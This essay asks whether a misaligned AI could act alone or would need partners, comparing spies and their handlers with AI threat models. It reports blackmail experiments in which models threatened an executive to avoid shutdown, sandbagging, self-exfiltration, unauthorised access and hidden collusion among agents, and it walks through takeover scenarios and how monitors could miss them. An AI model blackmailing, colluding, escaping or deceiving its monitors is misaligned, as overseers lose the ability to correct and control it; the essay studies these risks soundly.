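# Whether a misaligned AI could act alone or would need partners

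## What does a spy's handler do, and does a misaligned AI have one?

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers cannot reliably rule out misalignment, and organisations already give AI systems the sort of access they used to reserve for vetted staff. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) describe a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users, and AI models used on the US military's classified networks. They argue that agencies should treat these models as they treat employees who might betray them. A model with an employee's access could cause the same leaks, thefts and sabotage (deliberate damage to work, systems or research in the insider's care).

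A spy usually works for a handler, the intelligence officer who recruits, instructs and pays the spy and receives the stolen material. Contact with handlers has exposed many spies. An AI that acquired its aims in training may have no handler. Whether that makes it harder to catch depends on how much it can do alone and whether an ambitious aim would require help from other AIs or from people.

### What a handler supplies

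A handler's job starts with recruitment. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 59% volunteered and 41% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services did about three-fifths of that recruiting, and friends or relatives did the rest.

A volunteer has to find a buyer, which is dangerous. A quarter of the recent volunteers contacted a foreign embassy, although the FBI watches the entrances of the most likely embassies and tries to tap their telephones. In *Cold War Spies*, a study of 139 Americans charged with spying, Taylor and Snow (1997) count at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy to offer secrets. FBI agents met all of them, bought what they had and arrested them. One would-be spy threw a package of classified papers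 over the embassy wall with a note asking for money, but the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department.

After recruiting a spy, a handler sends instructions on what to look for, where to leave it and when to make contact. The spy has to read these somewhere, and someone may see them do it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the US Department of Justice Inspector General's report on the case, his first period of spying ended when his wife came upon him in the basement with a message from the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

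Handlers also pay their spies. Taylor and Snow explain that intelligence officers learn to introduce money as quickly as possible, because a payment and a signed receipt create something like a contract. A spy who acts from ideology or revenge is less under the officer's control. But spending the money can help expose the spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who earned at least $1.4 million from the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of $62,000. He passed his polygraph tests. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) attributes his capture to a financial investigation, reports from sources and an inquiry across agencies. Payment is now a weaker clue, since Herbig found that 68% of the offenders since 1990 received none.

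Last, the handler provides a route for the stolen material, such as a meeting or a dead drop, a hiding place where one party leaves a package for the other to collect. In Herbig's data since 1990, meetings in person make up 57% of the entries for which public sources reveal the method, and dead drops make up 6%, though the authorities often withhold such details. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, thinks both methods could regain importance as AI-made forgeries make digital messages harder to trust (Defense One, 2026).

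### How the other side gives a spy away

Hanssen was fairly careful in his contact with the KGB. In October 1985, according to Time's *The FBI Spy*, he wrote to a KGB officer in Washington and enclosed a sealed envelope for Viktor Cherkashin, the colonel who was already running Ames. He called himself "Ramon Garcia", kept his real name from his handlers and traded documents for cash at dead drops. The KGB gave him at least $500,000 and three diamonds over the next six years. The FBI knew it had a serious leak somewhere but spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. In 1999 Hanssen found that investigation on the FBI's computer system and followed its progress there.

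FBI investigators identified Robert Hanssen after they sought out disaffected Russian intelligence veterans and one of them handed over a file. It held a recording of Hanssen's voice and a rubbish bag, according to CBS News' *Robert Hanssen, former FBI agent convicted of spying for Russia*. Time reports that FBI technicians matched two fingerprints from a piece of the bag to the card in his personnel file. In February 2001 agents found $50,000 waiting for him at a dead drop, and they arrested him six days later, after he left a package at another.

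Although Hanssen could choose what to tell his handlers, he could not control what they kept. For this reason, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General advised the FBI to put more resources into recruiting officers of hostile services who are likely to know of spies inside American agencies.

A recipient who isn't a professional can have the same effect. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, began emailing a jihadist website in London in 2000. The authorities "stumbled on" him, as Herbig puts it, through two other terrorism arrests rather than through anything the Navy had noticed about him. A raid on the home of the website's founder turned up a disk with the transit plan of Abujihaad's battle group and notes on the ships' weak points. Then a former roommate, arrested over a separate plot, told investigators that Abujihaad had cried when he heard of the founder's arrest and started deleting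 his emails.

*Treason 101*, an undated US government text on how investigators catch spies, reports that about half of the Americans with security clearances arrested for espionage were discovered through a defector, an agent or a friend inside the foreign service they worked for. Over a 20-year period the authorities arrested 26% before they could do any damage and caught 47% in their first year. The text credits those early arrests to routine monitoring, which also depends on the handler, because counterintelligence officers know many of the foreign intelligence officers in the country, including where they live and work, and can wait for a newcomer to approach one. The other routes it lists are a tip from a friend or spouse (the former wife of John Walker, who ran a Navy spy ring, reported him to the FBI) and the spy's own mistakes.

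Most of the known cases offered such an opening. Herbig classifies 94% of the offenders who began between 1947 and 1979 as classic spies, meaning they dealt in secrets for a foreign government. The share was 95% in the 1980s and 78% from 1990 to 2015.

All these figures describe people who were caught. Taylor and Snow say their list leaves out undetected traitors, and nobody knows how many there are. Insiders with no foreign contact may be rare in the data because they are rare in reality, or because the best method of finding spies does not work on them.

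### Insiders who had no handler

Some insiders without handlers are still discovered, often because their actions are easy to notice. Samuel Morison, a US naval intelligence analyst, gave three secret satellite photographs to Jane's, a defence publisher where he worked part-time and hoped to impress his superiors. Jane's printed them, which made the leak obvious. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, passed documents to journalists in 2013 and then named himself in public. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, sent military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks and confided in a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who told the authorities.

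None of these leakers reported to an intelligence officer, but each needed a publisher, and Manning was caught through a confidant much as others were caught through a handler. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, came closer to acting entirely alone. He denied the city administrative control over parts of its fibre-optic network, which didn't require him to deliver anything to anyone. The city noticed because a lockout is obvious to the people locked out. A saboteur who introduced small faults and kept quiet would have left much less evidence.

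Auditing an insider's computer use can also expose him, even if he passes nothing to a recipient and does nothing conspicuous. Hanssen searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his home address and the sites of his dead drops, and ran thousands of other searches for files he had no reason to see. The system could record all this, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have marked him as someone worth investigating. This matters for AI because the conclusion rests on the insider's own conduct and would hold even if he had no handler.

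### The case of a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI does not need most of what a handler provides. Its aims came from training, so nobody had to recruit it, and it needs no salary or instructions from abroad. Graves observes that AI models do not betray their users for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the motives that counterintelligence officers look for in people. If the AI aims to sabotage its assigned work, it also does not need a way to pass on stolen material. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, which compares human spies with AIs that secretly pursue their own aims, notes that spies may be easier to provoke into blatant misconduct, in part because they need to communicate with their handlers. If an AI has no handler, investigators cannot find it by watching an embassy or approaching a Russian intelligence veteran.

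According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, infrastructure traces are also less useful when all of a system's access is authorised. Detection then depends on noticing behaviour that departs from what people intended. This is the job of monitors, the people or programs that read an AI's actions, messages or reasoning to look for misconduct. The reasoning they read is usually the chain of thought, which a model writes out before it acts or answers.

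The argument does not cover every misaligned AI. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, place insiders on a scale from self-directed to directed by an outside party, and they include AI systems because a hostile state might subvert one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checks one AI safety case against British guidance on insider risk and similarly concludes that the danger can come from witting or unwitting collaboration between an AI and people, or from manipulation by an outsider. An AI working for a foreign state effectively has a handler, and the old methods may well work on it.

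Investigators have no handler to look for, but they can do things to an AI that nobody could do to Hanssen. Graves notes that an agency can pause an AI, copy it, question it repeatedly and examine its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. It is uncertain how far this makes up for the missing handler, because researchers can so far translate only part of a model's internal activity into terms people can read.

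The main reply to this argument is that a handler provides abilities the spy lacks, as well as creating evidence that can expose the spy. Hanssen could copy the names of American sources in Moscow, but only the Soviet state could arrest and execute them. Martin and Mercer judge that human insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside party recruits and directs them. On this view, an AI with no handler is harder to catch but also less able to do anything big.

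A misaligned AI might need partners to carry out a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over human institutions and people cannot take it back. It might also need them for a rogue deployment, in which AI instances keep running on computers without the owner's knowledge or control. A partner is any copy of the AI, other model or person whose actions help the AI towards its aim, knowingly or not. Partners need a channel, which is any means of passing information between them, whether or not somebody built it for that purpose. It could be a shared folder or a comment in computer code. The AI would then have to do some of what a handler does: recruit partners, tell them what it wants, perhaps reward them, and move files. Each step could leave a record or be noticed by someone who reports it.

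This reply is persuasive only for aims that require partners, and it doesn't address the damage an AI can do within its assigned work. The comparison with handlers is also looser than it first appears. The KGB kept a file on Hanssen for its own reasons, and people with access to that file could be won over. An AI's partners might keep no file. On the other hand, their messages might pass through the developer's computers, where finding them would be much easier than getting evidence out of Moscow.

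### Four degrees of acting alone

The meaning of "alone" is fairly clear for a human spy but less clear for an AI, because a developer can run the same model many times at once. Each running session is called an instance and has its own task, working memory and end point. Instances that run from the same weights are copies of each other, and whoever holds the weights can start more. A thousand copies might count as one insider or as a thousand, so it helps to separate four situations.

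- One instance acts by itself, with only its own task, memory and access. It has no partner, so there is no contact for anyone to discover. Childs is the nearest human parallel.
- Several copies work towards the same end without exchanging messages. Each acts on a prediction of what the others will do, which is called tacit coordination. An investigator could intercept nothing and would have to spot a pattern across separate actions.
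- Copies exchange messages through some channel. When agents hide their cooperation from those who oversee them, or cooperate against orders, this is collusion. There is now something to intercept, although every party to it is the same model.
- The group includes other models or people. This is closest to Hanssen and the KGB. The members bring different abilities, and they may also have their own reasons to refuse or to inform. Some may not know that they are helping.

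A single plan can involve more than one of these. Hanssen spent over a year collecting the documents that he left at a dead drop in November 2000. He could collect them alone but needed help to get them to Moscow.

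## What can one AI instance do without any help?

An AI instance can do serious harm by itself if one action is enough and its job already gives it the access it needs. In a few minutes it could leak a secret, delete records or alter the code behind an experiment. Larger aims usually take many actions over days or weeks, often on systems that a single instance never uses.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a way to sort harms along these lines. It rates each route to sabotage by frequency, meaning how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe, and complexity, meaning how hard the most difficult action would be. The report was published in February and is based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

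### Harms that take one act

To leak a secret, an instance needs permission to read it and a way to send it out, such as an email account. Leaking takes minutes and hardly any skill. Someone has to read the leak, as Manning and Snowden needed publishers, but the reader doesn't have to agree to anything beforehand. A pilot version of Anthropic's report (2025) listed leaks that damage the developer as a route to catastrophe, but the 2026 list omits them.

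Deleting data is just as quick for an instance with permission to change the records. The damage lasts only if nobody kept a backup.

Corrupting research takes more judgement. An instance could insert a bug or change a result within an hour, but it would have to pick an experiment that matters and nobody will check. Anthropic's researchers try not to rely too heavily on one result, and they investigate a finding further as they come to depend on it. The company therefore thinks it would be hard to sabotage research through a few well-chosen acts.

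Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, also takes fairly few actions, but they are highly suspicious. The instance would need detailed knowledge of the company's systems, and it would then need computers to run on and money to pay for them.

Limited ability is a weak safeguard against the easier of these harms. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman calls the argument that models lack the capability "pretty dubious for simple forms of sabotage". He thinks models are smart enough to cause a decent amount of harm with no monitoring and nobody trying to stop them.

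### What a single run cannot do

An instance works within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Suppose that, during a coding job, Claude reads text that triggers misaligned behaviour. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this instance would already have the means to cause a catastrophe within the same window. To cause one, it would have to continue the plan in other sessions.

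A new session usually starts with no memory of the last one. In principle, each instance could work out the same plan again, but Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not do this often without leaving obvious evidence, because it was poor at complex reasoning unless it wrote the steps down. Saved notes would solve the memory problem, but someone might read them. During a long session, software may summarize the earlier work so that the model can continue, and Anthropic thinks a monitor or user might notice a hidden plan then too.

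An instance also knows little about the company beyond its own task. It may not know which experiment the company will rely on, who reviews the code or how closely anyone is watching. A human employee picks up much of this over months on the job. Anthropic lists misjudging the monitoring among the mistakes a model would have to reliably avoid to carry out any difficult sabotage.

An instance is also limited by its budget. The operator decides how much computing time a run gets, and an escaped instance would have to earn or steal the money to buy more. Anthropic saw a substantial chance that an escaped Opus 4.6 would shut down for lack of funds or because of technical errors, even if nobody was looking for it.

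Some sabotage, such as poisoning a future model's training data, has no effect until after the run has ended, so the instance cannot learn whether it worked. The instance would have to supply enough bad examples to change the new model's behaviour, but few and subtle enough not to prompt an investigation. Finding that balance would normally take trial and error, but the instance will have stopped before anyone trains the new model. The poisoning would also have to survive later audits, which Anthropic expects to be better than its current ones.

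Models have improved quickly at long tasks, so that limit may not last. In February, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 said no, and staff pointed to its trouble managing week-long tasks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in cases where progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. A saboteur needs those skills, so an AI that can program well for a week may not be able to deceive its overseers for that long.

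### The blackmail experiments

The best-known tests of what a single instance might do date from 2025. In the main one, as Graves describes it, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the messages that Kyle, an executive, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It wrote to Kyle, threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

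Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the models could kill the executive by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment.

The instance in Kyle's case needed only an email account and a few messages to make its threat, with no help from a copy or an accomplice. Blackmail is still an odd example of acting alone, because it works only if the victim complies, whereas cancelling the emergency alert would have required nobody's cooperation. Blackmail also alerts the victim immediately.

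The researchers had put the motive, the secret and the means in the same inbox. Pistillo and colleagues cite these experiments in their June 2026 memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They take the results as evidence of what models can do, and caution that deployed models may not behave this way.

Newer Claude models no longer fail this test. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem and how Anthropic changed its training in response. According to Graves's summary, examples of correct behaviour made little difference, while teaching the reasons behind good behaviour was far more effective. The new material included stories in which AI characters face similar pressure, refuse to do harm and explain why.

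A score of zero on a famous test is only moderately reassuring, since a model might behave well partly because it recognises the test. Graves notes that when Anthropic translated some of its models' internal activity into text, it found signs that two of them, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, suspected a test more often than they said in their answers.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report four further failures in frontier models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. An instance can sabotage code by itself, whereas fraud and whistleblowing involve a person whom the model helps. Sabotage is also less conspicuous than blackmail, since a bug may go unnoticed for months.

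### A single model inside government

A misaligned instance can do more harm alone if the organisation using it has already given it valuable access, because it does not need to break in. Pistillo and colleagues describe examples of such access in the US government. Military staff can build AI agents that work with the Department of War's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models to search for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, and AI systems reportedly help to identify and prioritise targets in live operations.

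The memorandum compares behaviour seen in tests to the offences of human insiders. A model that decided by itself to report wrongdoing to outsiders could be committing a leak if its report contained classified material. A model that copied its own weights might be stealing government property. Pistillo and colleagues also cite tests in which models secretly gained access to prohibited tools, which would increase the harm one instance could do. They mention only occasional anomalies outside the laboratory, so they argue from access and capability more than from a record of actual harm.

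An instance could also distort what officials believe. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would help draft the agency's key judgments within a couple of years. Graves gives the example of an agent that prepares an analyst's morning brief. The agent chooses which reports to include before the analyst has read anything, so one instance could slant that brief without stating anything false.

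Steering a government would be much harder. Anthropic thinks an AI would have to choose carefully what to show officials and their advisers, over many interactions, without making anyone suspicious. In February the company was somewhat reassured by how cautiously governments adopt new technology. That caution is less reassuring given the rapid adoption Pistillo and colleagues described four months later, at least in the case of the military and intelligence agencies.

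### What the 2026 risk assessments assume

Anthropic's report describes eight routes by which sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe. The table gives the company's ratings for each route and the help it seems to require.

| Route | Frequency | Complexity | Help required beyond one instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low | Many instances that each underperform |
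| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Possibly none, if the instance is working on the right experiment |
| Security flaws planted for later models | Low | High | A later model that finds and uses the flaw |
| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Moderate | Other sessions, since one cannot produce enough data |
| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Low | High | New copies running on outside computers |
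| Lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate | High | At least one more instance, which keeps running |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Depends on the method |
| Distorted government decisions | High | Moderate | Probably instances in many offices |

Targeted sabotage is the only route on the list that one instance might complete alone. One instance could start several of the others, but they would then depend on a copy or a later model.

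Any AI instance can deliberately do poor work, which researchers call sandbagging, by writing buggy code or pursuing an unpromising idea. A single case would look like an ordinary mistake, but it would also do little damage. A very large number of instances would have to underperform to hold back the whole field. Anthropic estimated in February that selective sandbagging would probably not make any given experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, because people still took part in every critical stage of the research. The company expects to hand more of this research to AI over time.

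The main scenario in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is a rogue deployment, which METR defined as the work of a set of agents. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. One instance might therefore be able to start a rogue deployment, but METR expected anything bigger to fail for the time being, and warned that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

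METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This suggests that agents acting alone already misbehave often, but mostly for the sake of the task at hand.

### Acts that nobody can undo

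Anthropic relies partly on the argument that a lone act is not much of a threat because people will notice it and correct it. It says that staff could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of attempts would lead them to search for the rest. It also expects most routes to catastrophe to take at least a few days to become irreversible. The argument is fairly convincing for bugs and false results, since researchers can fix the code and repeat the experiment.

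This argument is much less convincing for secrets. Catching Hanssen years later could not save sources whom the Soviet Union had already executed. Graves makes a similar point about slanted intelligence, writing that a company can patch its model but "cannot recall an intelligence estimate". Officials would have to work out which decisions had relied on the estimate, and may already have acted on some of them. In the emergency-alert scenario, one cancelled message would have led to a death.

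The risk from stolen weights is more disputed. Anthropic acknowledges that an escaped model could expose its weights to theft by criminals or other hostile groups, even if it failed to operate independently. But in February the company thought the stakes were limited, and suggested that catching Claude trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add.

That judgement concerned Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since built stronger models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of them, Model 2, appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's top model, Mythos, and that the company has no plans to release it. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report,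 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything but quite bad.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice in time. In his paraphrase, Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much before succeeding that someone would catch it. He objects that early signs of a dangerous plan might look like the minor misconduct that developers already detect and tolerate.

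Recent events give him some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz points out that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered the problem only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

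That is about one incident for every 47,000 occasions. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But people run these models far more than 141,006 times, so even very rare misconduct will happen somewhere. Most such acts would be unrelated and would not add up to a larger plan, but a leak of classified material would do damage even if every other instance behaved well.

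## Does a takeover require more than one AI?

The best-known accounts of an AI takeover all involve more than one running instance. They disagree about whether the AI would also need other models or people, and whether enough capability would remove that need. These accounts are forecasts or fiction, so they are weak evidence about what will happen, but they are more useful for showing which steps would be hard for a single instance.

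### Hundreds of millions of copies

If there were enough AI systems, they might be able to defeat people without being cleverer. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company that trains an AI able to do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could run a huge number of copies.

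Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. With as much computing as it used for training, the company could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal more than 1,000 times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

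Karnofsky adapted these figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. The total depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky used a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the full estimate would cut the total to about 30 million. However, he notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give a higher number than his.

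The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions. But they would still run on servers that people can switch off, so he argues they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could operate safely.

Most of the ways he describes for AIs to get a headquarters involve people. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the site hard for the authorities to identify. The AIs might make a deal with a government. They could also deceive the company that runs them, making its staff unwitting partners who believe the servers are doing profitable work when they are actually serving as the headquarters.

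Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be just as dangerous, because anyone who can get hold of computers can create more. One AI could start a takeover alone, but it would soon need copies of itself and help from people. It could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and recruit people to rent more machines. From outside, this might look like an investment firm buying computing power.

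### Would the copies act together?

In his essay, Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves their motives for later essays and mentions in a footnote that they could simply open email accounts and write to each other. But 300 million copies of an AI could act together only if they wanted the same outcome, were willing to take risks for it and were able to organise.

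Copies of one model probably have similar goals. In an essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects copies to share long-term goals more often than different models would. But he warns that each copy's goal might be power for itself, which would make them rivals, like clones of a psychopathic egoist.

A copy that shares the aim may still be unwilling to act on it. It might expect the attempt to fail, object to the lying and theft involved, or be satisfied with its current work.

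The copies must also find and trust each other without alerting their owners. Email is a poor way to do that, because a company could read the mailbox, or an employee could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. More advanced methods have a similar problem. If one AI could check another's intentions by examining its weights, the developer, who holds those weights, could probably do so too. A scenario in which AIs can easily verify each other's loyalty while people learn nothing about it needs a reason why people couldn't use the same methods.

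This objection is strongest for AIs that belong to different companies, because each company trains its own model and has reason to keep it loyal. It is weaker for copies inside one company, which come from the same training and often share files and tasks at work.

### Waiting for others to move

An AI's willingness to rebel may depend on what it expects other AIs to do. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to alignment researchers, Paul Christiano describes a future in which AI systems write most computer code, run factories and data centres, and make most financial trades. They also do most of the monitoring and law enforcement, because events have become too fast and complicated for people to follow.

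A single misbehaving AI is not generally a problem in this world, because other AIs would oppose it or report it to people who could correct it. Rebelling makes sense for one AI only if the others will rebel too.

Christiano compares an AI takeover to a revolt or coup, with two possible stable states. In one, people are in control and every AI behaves because it expects the others to stop it if it rebels. In the other, people have lost control and no AI fears the rest. A war could push the world from the first state to the second by making it harder for people to notice and respond to trouble. A few AIs could also start a cascade if their behaviour made human control look weaker, leading more AIs to rebel.

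If this is right, good behaviour today is weak evidence of what the same systems would do once a takeover became possible. Minor failures could be useful warnings, but Christiano worries about how developers will respond. If they train a model never to repeat a small act of sabotage, it may learn to avoid sabotage altogether, or to wait until it can attempt something too big for anyone to correct.

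Christiano considers this the most likely route to catastrophe, more likely than one AI plotting to outmanoeuvre humanity. He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent. This route requires more partners than any other described here, because the AIs that guard against rebellion would have to join it or stand aside.

### Successors, officials and a rival

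*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives a more detailed list of partners. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, which amounts to the thinking time of 15 million people. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence.

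Agent-4 first needs a more capable successor. When OpenBrain asks it to help design Agent-5, it secretly makes Agent-5 loyal to itself instead of to the company. Copies of Agent-4 share the large amount of research this takes. OpenBrain then relies on three older models to monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third, Agent-4, is colluding with Agent-5.

Next, Agent-5 needs people. It becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, who give it more freedom and eventually deploy it in the armed forces. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but it judges this too risky because people could probably still shut it down. It prefers to gain power by giving good advice and trading favours. Human workers build its first factories, following instructions through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

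Agent-5 also has to deal with DeepCent-2, China's leading AI, which recognises what Agent-5 is doing. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, but has different aims. The two agree to support each other against humanity, and in 2029 they persuade the American and Chinese governments to replace both of them with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs rather than both countries, as the governments believe it will.

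The replacement is meant to solve the problem of trust. Each side runs Consensus-1 on more and more of its own chips while inspectors watch. If one side broke the deal when 30% of the chips had been replaced, it would have to fight the Consensus-1 systems on those chips as well as its rival. In the scenario, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that this bargain is implausible because Agent-5 is much more powerful than DeepCent-2 and has no clear reason to share control, and because negotiations would be difficult. The critique adds that the scenario overlooks other large American AI companies, whose models would have their own interests. It also questions the earlier step, since Agent-4 might refuse to build a successor it couldn't be sure of controlling.

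*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a race with more competitors. In it, the US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 has prepared for this, but regards copying its weights to outside servers as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no alibi if caught. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and forms an alliance with the Chinese model, Deep-1. Later it offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen countries start using it.

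Even with this help, the AIs estimate their chance of takeover at only 10%. They bargain with Elara-3, an American model that is loyal to people, and settle for a share of outer space, of which Agent-4 gets 25%. The story doesn't show whether real AIs would make such alliances, but it depicts even a superhuman AI as needing a lot of help once it has strong competitors.

### From a rogue deployment to a government

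In Cotra's more recent forecast, from August 2026, a misaligned AI starts inside a single company and needs fewer partners. The forecast followed a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, expects that agents will soon be capable of a hidden and lasting rogue deployment.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra explained why agents would want a rogue deployment. The agents in July each had an assigned task and a limited budget, and they apparently lacked permission to launch more agents during the period the investigators studied. An agent that gained this permission could launch others that followed its instructions and ran without the usual monitoring. The first benefit is therefore more copies, which would not have to spend time on the company's work.

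Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents using a small share of a company's computers. The company trains new models every few weeks, and the agents could invite each one to join them, so they would not have to invent a better AI themselves. If they had broken further into the company's systems, they could also poison a new model's training data to make it more loyal to them.

The newer models would then help weaken security and hide the deployment. As the company handed more of its research and operations to AI, the rogue group could gradually gain control of the business and the development of later systems. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems, which would give the group a way to seize power over them too.

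This path needs copies and later models as active partners. It also needs people, but mainly to keep paying for computers, training new models and giving them more responsibility. Without the later models, a few thousand agents would be stuck with their original abilities while the company's defences improved.

Cotra thinks agents may already be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment, and that if they can't, they probably will be able to within six months unless security improves dramatically. This forecast covers only the first step, and Cotra gives no date for the path from there to control of a government. METR found in May that a determined company could still shut down a large deployment, so that path depends on the deployment staying unnoticed, or on the company no longer being able to respond without relying on compromised AI.

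### Could one superhuman AI manage without partners?

A sufficiently capable AI might not need this help. It could earn or steal money without human allies and break into computers without an insider. If it could design better machines than people can, it might build its own factories and weapons. It would have no reason to bargain with weaker rivals, and it could avoid telling anyone its plans. Nick Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other abilities large enough for the AI to take over the world.

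Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their story, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that escapes and eventually destroys humanity. No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable, a choice the book's website defends partly on grounds of realism.

It's debatable whether Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acts alone. In the book, it has a long-term memory and can think across many machines as one unified mind, so it doesn't have to coordinate separate copies of itself. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a retelling in which Sable is more like a scaled-up version of today's language models and runs as many separate copies. The plot still works, but the copies have to coordinate.

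The argument for a lone takeover also depends on the AI becoming far more capable than everyone else before they can react. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path for Sable. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and moved straight to superintelligence.

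If progress is slower, the first superhuman AI will meet stronger opposition. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that several years of roughly human-level AI would change the world in crucial ways before a far more capable system arrived. Carlsmith agrees that somewhat weaker AIs would already have improved cybersecurity and might be helping to watch the new system. Competing companies would have strong models too. Even so, his best guess is that a minimal superintelligence could easily get past today's best security measures, and he finds it disturbingly plausible that the first one could take over alone if progress were extremely fast.

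An AI without partners could copy itself in minutes, but it would find physical production harder, because factories take time to build and someone has to keep the power stations running. If it had killed or disabled everyone, it could use the existing stock of chips for some years, but it would need robots to do repairs and eventually to make more robots.

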